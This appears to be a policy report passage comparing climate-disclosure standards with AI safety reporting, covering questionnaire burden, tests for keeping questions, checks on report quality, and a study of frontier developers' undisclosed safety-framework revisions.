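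The IFRS Foundation's *Progress on Corporate Climate-related Disclosures* (2024) puts that share at only 44% for fiscal year 2023, but it uses a broader sample of 3,814 companies. Among those same companies, the share rose from 38% the year before, so the lower figure doesn't show a collapse after the TCFD disbanded. The table shows how many of the companies made each disclosure.

| Recommended disclosure | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 |
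|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas emissions | 53% | 63% |
| The board's oversight | 48% | 55% |
| Climate-related metrics | 46% | 54% |
| Climate-related targets | 48% | 53% |
| Risks and opportunities, and their effect on the business (two disclosures) | 33–34% | 37–38% |
| Management's role | 31% | 34% |
| How the company manages the risks | 30% | 34% |
| How it identifies the risks | 25% | 28% |
| How this fits into its overall risk management | 16% | 18% |
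| Whether its strategy would hold up in different climate scenarios | 9% | 11% |

Every rate rose, but only 2–3% of companies made all 11 disclosures. The rates add up to about 4.3 disclosures per company in 2023, up from 3.7. The foundation reports higher averages, 5.2, up from 5.1, which fit the table only if they exclude companies that disclosed nothing. Much of the growth may therefore have come from companies starting to disclose, since the share making at least one disclosure rose from 73% to 82%.

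Companies were almost six times as likely to report their emissions as to report on the resilience of their strategy. The difficulty of the resilience disclosure helps explain this gap, which the length of the list can't. In a 2022 survey of more than 200 companies, almost 90% rated that disclosure as somewhat or very difficult. It requires a company to imagine several futures and work out how its business would do in each.

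These figures come from software that looks for matching text in English-language reports and doesn't judge the text's quality, so they can't rule out an increase in empty statements. In a review of earlier research, New Zealand's standard-setter, the XRB, found strong evidence of "cheap talk" and cherry-picking in voluntary climate reports.

### Investors and the law

Companies had other reasons to disclose more. In 2025, 640 investors with $127 trillion in assets asked CDP to collect data for them, and more than 270 large buyers used it to send requests to about 45,000 suppliers, according to CDP's *Keeping Pace* (2026). A supplier may not feel free to refuse its biggest customer. But CDP received answers from about 22,100 companies that year, so even if all of them were suppliers, more than half of the suppliers did not answer.

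Legal requirements grew while the standards were merging. The Financial Stability Board's *Achieving consistent and comparable climate-related disclosures* (2024) reports that by 2024, 17 of the Board's member jurisdictions had set or proposed disclosure requirements, some of them voluntary, that drew on the ISSB's and TCFD's work. European companies made an average of 6.4 of the TCFD's 11 recommended disclosures in fiscal year 2023, compared with 4.1 in North America. The recommendations were the same in both regions, so the difference must have another cause, such as the law, investors or the mix of industries.

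Merging may have worked mainly by giving governments a single text to adopt, which would have been easier than choosing between four competing standards. By September 2024, 30 jurisdictions had decided to use the ISSB's standards or were taking steps to do so. S&P Global (2026) reported that 35 had adopted them by 22 July 2026 and another 11 planned to.

However, adoption doesn't guarantee reports. Nigeria announced in 2022 that it would be an early adopter, but it has moved the start of compulsory reporting from 2027 to 2028, so the first compulsory reports will appear in 2029, according to Oyerinde and Olatubosun's *Fourteen Months to Go*. The United Kingdom's new rules for listed companies take effect in 2027 on a "comply or explain" basis. Legal 500's *The UK's New ISSB-based Sustainability Reporting Rules For Listed Companies* (2026) notes that regulators first proposed mandatory climate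 disclosures.

A weak law may also achieve little. Researchers quoted in Nyenrode Business University's *Mandating company reporting won't enhance transparency, finds research* studied an earlier EU directive that gave companies a lot of freedom in how to report. They concluded that this freedom and the lack of enforcement made the directive ineffective for companies with weak incentives to disclose anything meaningful.

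### CDP after the merger

CDP is the best place to look for an effect of duplication on uptake, because companies can still decline its requests. Its first request, in the early 2000s, received 235 responses. Before CDP adopted the ISSB's climate standard, more than 23,000 companies disclosed through it, 24% more than a year earlier, according to BusinessGreen's *Companies disclosing environmental impacts through CDP now account for over two-thirds*. BusinessGreen's *CDP* gives a lower figure, 22,777, as the record for 2024, so the yearly totals are not all consistent. But Trellis' *Why CDP faces an uncertain future after 25 years of progress* reports that in 2025 the number of companies fell for the first time.

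Many more companies stopped answering CDP than the fall in the total suggests. More than 4,400 companies answered for the first time in 2025, but the total still fell, so more than 4,400 that had answered in 2024 must have stopped, about a fifth of the total. Some may have merged or closed, but most probably decided not to answer.

Some companies now refer investors to the reports that the law requires. According to Trellis, a University of Zurich study of more than 3,400 companies in 36 countries found that companies were 5.5% less likely to respond to CDP after a government introduced compulsory disclosure. This is some of the most direct evidence that companies stop answering a voluntary request when another one covers the same information. The effect is small, though. If 60% of companies would have responded without the law, about 57% would respond with it.

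CDP had reduced the duplication in wording by copying the ISSB's questions, but it still ran a separate form with its own deadline, fees and scores. Companies also had complaints unrelated to duplication. One well-known American company received a D because CDP's software had recorded "not applicable" answers as missing, and CDP later corrected the grade to A-. A transport company asked CDP not to score it because some oil and gas companies had relatively high scores. An employee of a technology company told Trellis that she could no longer justify the time it took and that investors weren't asking for the answers.

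The companies that stayed gave more complete answers. CDP's *Scaling the Standard 2026* (2026) compares 10,413 disclosures from 2025 with the previous year's. The share of companies that answered at least 80% of the questions aligned with the ISSB's climate standard rose from 83% to 87%, though only 31% answered every question on climate metrics. Both years came after the alignment, so the comparison can't show the alignment's effect. If the companies that left had been the least thorough, the share would have risen even if no company had improved. CDP also has a financial interest in reporting good results. It charges companies fees, and in 2026 it sold a majority stake to the private equity firm Permira, according to OneStop ESG's *CDP Launches AI Tool as Corporate Disclosures Decline*.

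### Time, cost and who measured them

The TCFD ran the 2022 survey of companies itself and asked how hard its own recommendations were to follow, so the answers provide little evidence of the hours that companies spend on several overlapping questionnaires and ratings. Bloomberg Philanthropies supported the IFRS Foundation's later review, and Michael Bloomberg had chaired the TCFD. CDP has added an AI tool to reduce the time its questionnaire takes, which suggests that CDP takes the complaint seriously but doesn't show how much time companies were spending.

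Investors, whom the merger was supposed to help, don't seem to think the problem is solved. In a 2026 Morgan Stanley survey of 900 institutional investors, cited by the Governance & Accountability Institute, 64% rated the availability and consistency of data as a very significant concern, up from 47% in 2025. It was their top concern about sustainable investing.

The most detailed cost figures come from the European Union. EFRAG, a nonprofit that advises the European Commission on reporting standards, estimated what companies would save if the EU adopted EFRAG's proposal for simpler rules. The estimate is useful because it gives both the reduction in questions and the reduction in cost, but EFRAG was assessing its own proposal.

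### Europe's detailed standards and the retreat from them

The Commission adopted the first European Sustainability Reporting Standards in July 2023. They contained more than 1,000 data points, including voluntary ones, and many applied only if the subject was material to the company. They covered the company's effects on the world, as GRI does, as well as financial risks. The first reports covered 2024. In February 2025, when those reports were only starting to appear, the Commission proposed cutting back the rules.

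The resulting law, Omnibus I, took effect on 18 March 2026. Companies with up to 1,000 employees no longer have to report. The law also protects them from excessive requests by the larger companies they supply and drops the plan for additional industry-specific standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *EU Sustainability Omnibus I*. *Omnibus package*, by Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF, explains that larger companies may ask these suppliers only for information in a voluntary standard designed for small companies. Legally limiting what companies can ask their suppliers is an unusual remedy for duplicate requests, and it helps the companies with the fewest staff to answer them.

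The European Commission adopted simpler standards in July 2026. EFRAG's draft of them had 61% fewer mandatory data points than the original standards (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772*, 2026). Companies must use the new standards from financial year 2027 and may use them for 2026. EY (2026) expected them to enter into force on 10 November unless the European Parliament or the Council objected.

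EFRAG's draft cut mandatory data points by 61%, shortened the text and simplified the process for deciding what is material, but EFRAG expected companies to save an average of only 34% of their reporting costs over five years. Some of the work, such as collecting data from subsidiaries and getting approval for the report, probably takes about as long for 400 answers as for 1,000. EFRAG estimated total savings, including those of suppliers, at about €4.7 billion between 2027 and 2031. The Commission later changed the draft, so the actual savings could differ from these forecasts.

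Nobody put a comparable price on what readers would lose. EFRAG thought the cuts would not significantly affect the people who use the reports, but it assessed the benefits to them mainly in words because they are hard to quantify. The Commission's own changes show who may miss the information:

- Environmental campaigners will get figures only for primary microplastics, which are small when they enter the environment, and not for those that form when larger plastics break up.
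- Human rights groups will see only incidents that someone has substantiated and verified.
- Investors will wait another year for companies' estimates of how sustainability risks will affect their finances.
- Clients' investments can disappear from the reports of the asset managers that run them.

Companies may also leave out information that could seriously harm their commercial position. But a company whose climate plan has targets incompatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C must now say so.

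The number of data points can explain at most part of why Europe's standards failed. The companies in scope had no right to refuse, so any fatigue would have led to complaints and political pressure more than to missing reports. But lawmakers were retreating from short standards and long ones at the same time. Brazil, which had been using the ISSB's standards, abandoned compulsory reporting in June 2026, according to OneStop ESG. The United Kingdom softened its plans, and the United States proposed to rescind its federal climate rule.

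The Commission also continued to prescribe what companies report. It asked for the revised standard to prefer quantitative data points to narrative text and to separate mandatory questions from voluntary ones more clearly. A company with good records of its energy use can fill in a number quickly, but it needs a writer and a lawyer to produce a paragraph. The individual questions in the simpler standard may therefore be more rigid than those in the one it replaces.

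### What carries over to AI safety reporting

Standards written for the same readers were the easiest to merge. For frontier developers, this favours first merging the requirements of regulators in California, New York and Brussels, who all want to know whether a developer is controlling severe risks. Researchers who score companies want public evidence on a wider range of subjects, and a regulator that took over their questions would probably narrow them.

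CDP's experience also suggests that common wording isn't enough. If the OECD copied California's questions into its voluntary questionnaire, a developer could reasonably ask why it should answer them twice. The OECD could avoid this by accepting the report that California law requires and asking only for what the law leaves out. The World Economic Forum has proposed a similar arrangement for sustainability reports, which it calls "passporting", where a report that follows the ISSB's standards in one country would meet the requirements of another.

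The comparison is weakest on measurement. Companies report emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, but the total still depends on which operations they count. The new European standards let a company count either the operations it controls financially or those it runs, so a company that runs a plant for another owner would include the plant's emissions only under the second method. Severe AI risk has no accepted unit. The climate disclosure most like a safety report is the one on resilience, because it also involves reasoning about events that haven't happened. Only 11% of companies made that disclosure, even after six years of guidance and with just ten other items on the list. A standard-setter who merges AI safety questionnaires should expect the hardest questions to stay poorly answered.

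CDP lost thousands of respondents in a year and still covered companies worth nearly two-thirds of the world's stock market value. There are only a dozen or so frontier developers, so if two stopped reporting under a voluntary standard, readers could lose information about some of the most capable models. But having so few developers, and only a few regulators, also makes a common form easier to agree on.

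American courts may limit what a merged standard can require. On 9 November 2026 a federal appeals court temporarily blocked a California law on reporting climate-related financial risk and part of another on reporting emissions, according to Simpson Thacher (2026). The court let the state require companies to report their direct emissions and those from the energy they buy, but not those from suppliers and customers. It considered the blocked requirements to be compelled speech on matters beyond commerce. SB 53 also makes AI developers publish accounts of future risk, and a developer could try the same argument against it. Requests for test results, dates and incidents may be easier to defend in court than a request to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, though a safety regulator may need the explanation more.

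## Measuring the burden and cutting questions

Companies often complain about the time it takes to fill in overlapping questionnaires, but they rarely say how many hours they spend. Governments have been estimating those hours for decades. Their methods are rough, but a standard-setter can use them to compare two versions of a form before sending either out.

### Burden hours in the United States

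Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, first passed in 1980, US federal agencies must estimate how long a form will take before they use it. They multiply the number of respondents by the number of responses each gives a year and the average time per response. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (1995), this time includes reading instructions, searching for data, training staff and reviewing answers. An agency can leave out work that companies would do anyway. If a developer already publishes a system card, for example, only the extra work for the government's form would count.

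The agency must give the public 60 days to comment on the form and the accuracy of the estimate. It then applies for approval to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, which allows another 30 days for comments. The agency has to show that the form is no more burdensome than necessary, doesn't duplicate information it can already get, and has "practical utility", meaning that somebody will actually use the answers. OMB also considers whether the agency can process them in time. OMB won't approve a form that companies must file more than four times a year or answer in less than 30 days unless there is a special reason.

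Approval lasts at most three years. To renew it, the agency has to evaluate the burden the form has imposed and whether it still needs the answers. An approved form carries a control number, and agencies generally can't punish anyone for ignoring a form that lacks a valid number, unless a statute itself imposes the duty to report.

The US Paperwork Reduction Act applies when a federal agency puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies within a year, even if answering is voluntary. There are about a dozen frontier developers, but an agency probably couldn't avoid the Act by writing to nine of them, because a request to most of an industry is presumed to reach ten. The Act doesn't bind state governments, the EU, the OECD or investors, so most of the bodies that now question frontier developers don't have to estimate the burden of their questions.

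In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports from companies that planned very large AI training runs or computing clusters, with 30 days to answer its follow-up questions. It estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all companies together, without a breakdown by task (Federal Register, 2024). CCIA (2024), a trade group that also lobbies for a single national AI rule, divided this by 15 companies to get 333 hours each and said the figure "vastly underestimates" the work. It wanted reports once or twice a year instead.

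CCIA gave no figure of its own. Fifteen companies was the top of the department's range, which started at zero. With five companies, the same total would have allowed 1,000 hours each. Even 333 hours is far more than the three to four hours that OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* gives for its voluntary form.

### The Standard Cost Model in Europe

The Standard Cost Model converts the time into money. In the version in the European Commission's 2025 toolbox for lawmakers, the cost of a reporting duty is:

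hourly rate × hours per report × number of businesses × reports per year

Officials add up the cost of the new duties and subtract the cost of any duties the law removes. They estimate the hours for a "normally efficient" business, so a company with chaotic records doesn't inflate the estimate. In one of the Commission's examples, an engineer spends 25 hours gathering information and a clerk spends five filling in the form. Simplifying that form could save at most five of the 30 hours unless it also reduced the information the engineer has to gather.

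The model leaves out the cost of changing what a business does. If a law requires a factory to record its emissions and keep them below a limit, the model counts the cost of recording them but not the cost of new filters. It also leaves out the cost of tests that a product must pass to get a certificate. By the same logic, it would count the cost of writing up a test for biological misuse but might not count the cost of running it. However, the Commission does count assessments that a business needs to produce the required information, so a test that a developer runs only to fill in a prescribed field is a borderline case. A standard-setter who prescribes a measure should give the cost of both the test and the report, because leaving out the test could make an expensive request look cheap.

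### How accurate the estimates are

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 200 large information requests from four agencies. GAO's *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018) found that only the tax agency had surveyed respondents about the time they spent, and only for its two largest requests. The others relied on existing data, and on professional judgement where they had none. The Food and Drug Administration, for instance, assumed that a pharmacist needs five seconds to give a patient a medication guide. It raised its estimate to three minutes after a distributor pointed out that some pharmacists have to print the guide first.

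Some of the estimates OMB approved contained simple arithmetic errors. The Department of Transportation left a 30-second task out of its estimate for vehicle inspections and so understated the burden by about 450,000 hours a year. A health agency overstated another burden by more than 12 million hours.

Public comments seldom corrected such mistakes. Of 161 requests that agencies announced with a 60-day notice, 35 received comments, and only ten received comments about the burden. Frontier developers would probably respond more often, since they have policy staff and trade groups. But they benefit if officials believe that reporting takes a long time, so a standard-setter should ask them for time records as well as opinions.

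Errors of this size make national totals hard to interpret. OMB (2020) reports that Americans spent an estimated 11.5 billion hours on federal paperwork in fiscal year 2017. Revised estimates added about 62 million hours to that year's total, more than the roughly 50 million added by new laws and agencies' own decisions. The total can therefore rise or fall considerably even when the forms stay the same.

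The British government has a similar problem with its plan to cut the administrative cost of regulation by £5.6 billion, a quarter of an estimated £22.4 billion. HM Treasury's *Technical Annex* (2025) explains that the £22.4 billion is the midpoint between two estimates. The lower one, £19.0 billion, comes from a survey that asked businesses how many days a month they spend on regulation. The higher one, £25.9 billion, updates an estimate from 2010. The £6.9 billion gap between them is larger than the planned saving. The Treasury chose rough methods because auditors had suggested in 2008 that a detailed, representative measurement would be expensive and difficult.

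A body that deals with only a dozen developers can measure the burden more carefully. It should still trust a comparison between two forms, timed the same way, more than the total for either form.

### A formula for one developer

A developer or standard-setter can estimate the yearly work with a simple formula:

hours per year = requests × questions per request × hours per question + adaptation + review

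Adaptation is the time spent revising an existing answer for another reader, and review is the time lawyers and managers spend approving the text.

In the following invented example, four bodies each send a developer 40 questions, and each answer takes 1.5 hours:

4 × 40 × 1.5 = 240 hours

The four bodies then agree on a single set of 70 questions. The developer answers it once and spends ten hours adapting the result for each body:

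70 × 1.5 + 4 × 10 = 145 hours

The common set saves 95 hours, or about 40%. The saving disappears if adaptation takes more than about 34 hours for each body.

The example probably overstates the saving, because it assumes that a repeated question takes as long to answer as a new one. Of the 160 questions on the four separate forms, 90 were repeats. If the developer could copy and adjust those answers in half an hour each, the separate forms would take 150 hours, and merging them would save only five hours.

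Review could restore some of the saving. Suppose lawyers and managers spend 20 hours reviewing each of the four separate reports, but with a common set they spend 20 hours on the main text and five on each adapted version. Review then adds 80 hours to the separate reports and 40 to the common set, bringing the totals to 230 and 185. A standard-setter therefore needs to know how long repeated answers and approvals take before claiming that a merger will save much work.

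Money is a poor measure of the burden on companies this large. At €100 an hour, the original saving of 95 hours per developer comes to €114,000 a year across 12 developers, and a company with more than $500 million in revenue would hardly notice its share. Losing those hours might well matter if they came from the few people who can explain a particular evaluation, so hours should be recorded separately for each kind of staff.

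### When a shorter form yields more

A shorter form can produce more information if enough additional developers answer it. In a second invented example, a voluntary 60-question form goes to 12 developers. Six reply, and each gives substantive answers to 24 questions. A 25-question form gets replies from ten developers, who each answer 20.

| | Long form | Short form |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 60 | 25 |
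| Developers that reply | 6 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Substantive answers from each | 24 | 20 |
| Total substantive answers | 144 | 200 |

The result depends on how many more developers reply. The short form needs at least eight replies to collect more answers than the long one, since seven would supply only 140. In the postal trials that Edwards and colleagues pooled, shorter questionnaires raised the odds of a reply by 58%. If that applied here, the share of developers replying would rise from 50% to 61%, or about seven of the 12. The rise to ten is therefore optimistic unless the long form also deterred developers for reasons other than length, such as irrelevant questions.

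If the form is compulsory and all 12 developers reply, the 24-question version produces 288 answers and the 20-question version produces 240. Cutting questions is then worthwhile only if the remaining answers become more specific or readers have more time to use them.

Counting answers also treats them all as equally useful. Suppose only ten of the 60 questions could change a regulator's decision, and each of the six developers answered eight of them, giving the regulator 48 useful answers. If the short form keeps three of those ten questions and all ten developers answer them, the regulator has 30 useful answers, although the total number of answers has risen from 144 to 200. A standard-setter should therefore choose which questions to keep before deciding how many there will be.

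### A test for each question

A question belongs on the form if the standard-setter can name who will read the answer and a decision it could change, if no existing source contains the answer, and if developers' answers are likely to differ. The standard-setter can identify the decision by writing down beforehand what the reader would do after a good answer and after a bad one. A crosswalk between the form and existing sources will show which questions are already answered.

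The table applies this test to five possible questions in a confidential report to a regulator. The entries are illustrative.

| Question | Decision it could change | Existing source | Will answers differ? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you have a safety framework? | None | The developer's website | No | Cut |
| Do you support the UN's development goals? | None | Often the developer's website | Hardly | Cut |
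| How many days passed between the final test results and the release? | Whether to examine the tests more closely | Sometimes the model report | Yes | Keep, but accept a page reference |
| What share of known bad behaviour does your monitoring of internal models catch? | Whether to ask about further safeguards | Sometimes a risk report | Yes | Keep, but accept a page reference |
| Has anyone stolen model weights this year? | Whether to investigate | In the EU, an incident report | Probably not | Keep |

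American agencies already have to consider practical utility and duplication, but they assess a whole collection of information at once, so a long form can pass because some of its questions are useful. Testing each question separately makes it harder for useless ones to pass.

### Questions with one common answer

Information theory offers a way to measure how much developers' answers differ. The entropy of a yes/no question is the average amount that a reader learns from one answer, in bits. If *p* is the share of companies that say yes, the entropy is:

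H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

When half the companies say yes and half say no, *p* is 0.5 and the entropy is one bit per answer, the same as for a fair coin toss. When 19 of 20 say yes, *p* is 0.95 and the entropy is about 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits. A reader who guessed yes every time would be wrong only once. If all 20 say yes, the entropy is zero.

Rewording such a question can make it more useful. Suppose it offers the choices suggested earlier for the Hiroshima questionnaire ("in use", "on trial" and "planned") as well as "no". Of the 19 companies that would have said yes, suppose nine use the safeguard, six are trying it out and four only plan to use it. With the one company that answers "no", the entropy rises to about 1.7 bits.

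Entropy measures the variety of answers, though, not their importance. A question about postal addresses would have high entropy because every company would answer differently, but a safety regulator doesn't need to ask it repeatedly. A question that gets the same answer from almost everyone can still be worth asking, because a rare answer can matter more than all the others. For example, 19 developers might report that nobody has stolen their model weights while one reports a theft.

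A question may be worth asking even if every company answers yes. Each answer commits the company to a statement that a regulator can check later, and the regulator can see the change if a company answers no the following year. The regulator can reduce the work by asking the question in full once and then asking only whether the answer has changed. It also can't know that every company will answer yes until it asks, which is one reason to try the form out first.

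### Trying out the form

A pilot with three developers would be enough to find the worst problems. It should include one that already publishes long safety reports, one that publishes little, and one that lets anyone download its models. Staff at each company would log the time they spend finding information, writing and getting approval, and note which answers they copied from earlier documents. These records would supply the numbers for the formula.

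Someone should then interview the people who wrote the answers and ask what they thought each question meant, which models they covered and what they left out. If one company counted near misses as incidents and another didn't, the question needs to define "incident". According to GAO, OMB's guidance similarly recommends testing long or complex forms with focus groups or by watching people complete them.

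Three companies are too few for a meaningful average, so the standard-setter should publish each company's time separately. The first attempt will also take longer than later ones, because staff have to find out where the information is. A developer that hopes for a shorter form has reason to exaggerate its hours, but comparing the same task across companies can expose some of the exaggeration. If two developers took three hours to describe who can access their model weights and the third claims 60, the third should be able to explain the difference.

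There is some precedent for studying a few forms closely. GAO's 2006 *Paperwork Reduction Act*, which has the same title as the later audit, noted that the federal tax and environmental agencies had spent heavily on consulting the people who filled in their forms. Both agencies said this had greatly reduced the burden, though the figures were their own. GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring similar pilot projects.

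### A stable core, modules and expiry dates

After the pilot, the standard-setter can divide the questions into a short core for every developer and modules for particular situations. The core should change as little as possible, so that readers can compare one year with the next. Modules could cover downloadable models, AI agents or models that the developer uses only internally. To keep developers from skipping a module just because they dislike its questions, the form should state when each module applies and ask for a one-line reason when a developer leaves one out.

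Events should trigger most updates, much as in the standard Delaney and colleagues propose for internal use. A serious incident should be one of the triggers. In a quarter without a triggering event, a developer would only confirm that nothing had changed. The Commerce Department's proposal included a short notification of this kind, and CCIA asked for the same option for models a company had already reported and was still running. The weakness is that developers decide for themselves whether a change is big enough to report. A full set of answers once a year would limit how long a wrong decision could stay hidden.

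Every question should also have an expiry date. The three-year limit in the Code of Federal Regulations would suit the core questions, but questions about particular tests or products could expire after one year. The standard-setter would have to apply the question test again before renewing any question, instead of waiting for somebody to propose a cut. Renewal would also give developers a regular opportunity to lobby against inconvenient questions, so the standard-setter should publish its reason for dropping each question and name any developer that asked for the change.

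## Checking whether completed reports inform anyone

Even a short, well-tested form can be filled in with sentences that give readers no information. Anyone can check for this in an afternoon, because the most useful tests need no technical knowledge.

### Four tests for a completed report

A reader can sample pages, split the text into single claims and count how many contain a number, a date or a named method. This count would include "we ran the test ten times in May" but not "we take testing seriously". The share of such claims is more useful for comparing two reports than as a pass mark, because nobody has worked out what share a good report should reach. The reader also has to check that the detail supports the claim, because a company can truthfully report that its safety team grew by 40% without showing that its models are safer.

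The next step is to use the verbs to mark each claim as something the company does, is trying out or only plans. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) ranks verbs by how firmly they bind a company, with "must" and "will" first, then "intend" and "aim", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend". It puts plain present-tense statements in the top group because in a policy they describe a standing commitment. In a report on the past year, they deserve more suspicion. "We test our safeguards" can describe a routine that nobody has carried out for months, so the reader should look for the past tense and a date.

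A search for eight-word phrases shared with last year's report, a method Dyer and colleagues used on annual reports, quickly shows what the company has copied. Copied text may well be accurate when it states who can stop a release, but it can't be an accurate account of how the company tested a new model.

Finally, the reviewer should open every link given in place of an answer, and count the answer as blank unless the linked page contains it and has a date or version number.

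### The tests applied to one passage

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework accompanies its Responsible Scaling Policy and in places closely follows the wording of California's law. Zhu quotes two sentences on security testing from version 2. The first is "Security controls are regularly tested and independently reviewed to ensure effectiveness." In the second, Anthropic lists penetration tests, vulnerability reporting programmes, third-party risk assessments and incident response rehearsals, and says it uses what it learns to improve its security.

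The passage makes about seven claims: two about the controls, one about each of the four activities, and one about using the lessons. None gives a number or a date, and "regularly" could mean every week or every other year. Four name a kind of method, such as penetration testing. If naming a method is enough to pass, four of the seven claims pass; otherwise none do. It probably shouldn't be enough, because almost any large software company could write the same words.

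The passage is clearer about whether it describes practice or plans. It is in the present tense, so a reader can conclude that these activities take place, but not that any took place this year.

Readers can't compare the passage with the document's three earlier versions, because Anthropic has withdrawn them from the site that hosts it. But Zhu traces the passage to version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic committed to developing plans for audits. It expected the audits to include well-known outside experts checking a sample of its controls and tests, and it planned to share the findings with management. The newer text improves on this by describing a practice instead of a plan, but it no longer mentions the sample, the experts' qualifications or the report to management. A search for copied phrases would miss these changes, because Anthropic rewrote the passage.

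The passage has no links to check. A link would have helped elsewhere, because Anthropic didn't explain in its account of the revision where the audit commitments had gone.

A version that passed all the tests might read like this invented example:

> An outside firm tested access to our model weights for 15 days in March 2026. It found four serious weaknesses. We had fixed three by 30 June and plan to fix the fourth by September.

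This version is no longer than the original and would help a thief very little. In fairness to Anthropic, a framework describes standing policy, and readers wouldn't normally expect it to include the results of a particular test. That justification wouldn't apply if the same two sentences appeared in a model report or a risk report.

### Changes that developers don't announce

The missing audit details are part of a wider pattern. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of 12 developers' safety frameworks, along with any explanations the developers had published for their revisions, and traced 710 commitments through 12 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, the threshold that triggers it, who carries it out, how firmly it binds the company, what the company discloses or what happens as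 a result. Renumbering a section didn't count.

For eight of the pairs, the developer published some account of what it changed. These pairs contained 392 material changes. For 252 of them (64%), a reader of the developer's account alone would not have learned that the particular commitment had changed and in which direction. Under a more lenient standard, which only requires the account to mention the kind of commitment affected, 118 changes (30%) went unannounced. The other four pairs all came from xAI, which published no account.

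One version of Google DeepMind's framework, for example, set a threshold at AI research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version replaced the dates with "historical rates" and dropped the 2x figure, although the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

About three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to a less prominent place. Developers failed to identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of those that strengthened a commitment. On the lenient standard, the figures are 33% and 30%, so developers seem to describe these changes more vaguely than strengthening ones, but to omit only a slightly larger share of them. Zhu doesn't infer that the difference is intentional.

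The exact percentages are fairly uncertain. Zhu coded the changes with the help of Claude models, and no second person coded them independently. The models agreed well on which changes were material but less well on which ones the developer had announced. They are also made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study. Counting by framework section instead of by single commitment lowers the strict figure to 49% and the lenient one to 20%.

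Anthropic used more than 14,000 words to explain its move from version 2.2 to version 3.0 of its policy, but the explanation left 58 of 86 material changes unidentified on the strict standard. For most of its other revisions, Anthropic publishes a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every insertion and deletion. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while the shorter notes published with it would have left two unidentified on their own.

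Version control like programmers use would fix much of this. Each version would have its own number, date and permanent address, and a redline would accompany every revision. That would prevent developers from withdrawing old versions, as Anthropic did, or replacing a file without changing its label, which Zhu found nine times. But a redline marks a corrected comma the same way as an abandoned safeguard, so Zhu proposes that the law also require a list of material changes and the direction of each. California now requires a justification for a material change, and the EU's code requires a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. A developer can satisfy either requirement with a general statement. The list would be more prescriptive than either, but the extra work would be small because software can produce the redline and the staff who made the changes already know what they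 were.

### What outside scorers found

Several groups read developers' documents systematically and publish scores. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much companies disclose about their models, from training data to use after release. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has a panel of seven experts grade companies on safety in general. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the commitments in companies' frameworks, using standards adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

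| | Wan and colleagues | Future of Life Institute | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | December 2025 | July 2026 | December 2025 |
| Companies scored | 13 | 9 | 12 |
| Criteria | 100 | 37 | 65 |
| Evidence | Companies' own reports, or a search by the researchers | Public documents and a 35-question survey | Published frameworks |
| Companies that answered | 7 of the 23 contacted | 5 of 9 | No questionnaire |
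| Best score | 95 out of 100 (IBM) | C+ (Anthropic) | 34% (Anthropic) |
| Middle of the range | Average of 41 | D- | Median of 18% |
| Worst score | 14 (Midjourney and xAI) | F (DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI) | 8% (Cohere) |

The average score on the transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the criteria also changed (Stanford University, 2025), so the drop doesn't show how much more secretive companies became. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and nine stayed the same. Wan and colleagues also made some indicators stricter. A company could previously earn a point for describing its model as capable of "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. There is still some evidence of a real decline. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't.

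The index also covers much more than safety. A developer can lose points for not disclosing its water use or its organisation chart, so a low total score doesn't necessarily mean the developer discloses little about dangerous capabilities.

The Future of Life Institute's grades depend more on judgement. Its graders decide for themselves how to weight each indicator, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Some indicators measure a company's positions instead of its practices, such as whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it is safe. The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are true.

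Stelling and colleagues' scores are the easiest to check, because they publish a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780. They also calculated that a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. So most of the low scores can't be due to criteria that no company in the industry can meet. But they scored whether companies had made commitments, and a company can carry out a commitment poorly or follow a good practice that it never wrote down.

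These assessments are not entirely independent. Stelling and colleagues work for the nonprofit SaferAI, and the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade frameworks. If both criticise the same framework, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent reviews would be.

### Another set of questionnaires

The scorers also add to the number of requests. A company that took part in both surveys would have to report on 100 indicators for one and answer 35 questions for the other. In a rough comparison, seven of the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators have a close counterpart in the transparency index:

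- tests for dangerous capabilities
- outside testing before release
- rewards for reporting flaws
- system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives its model)
- rules for the model's behaviour
- whistleblowing policies
- ways of marking AI-generated content

The institute says it designed its survey to fill gaps in the public record, and almost half the questions are about whistleblowing. This limits overlap with what companies already publish, though their staff still have to work out which questions are new.

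The table shows which of the institute's nine companies took part.

| Company | Report for the transparency index, 2025 | Answers to the institute's survey, 2026 | Institute's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as Google | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D+ |
| Z.ai | No | Yes | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- |
| xAI | No | No | F |
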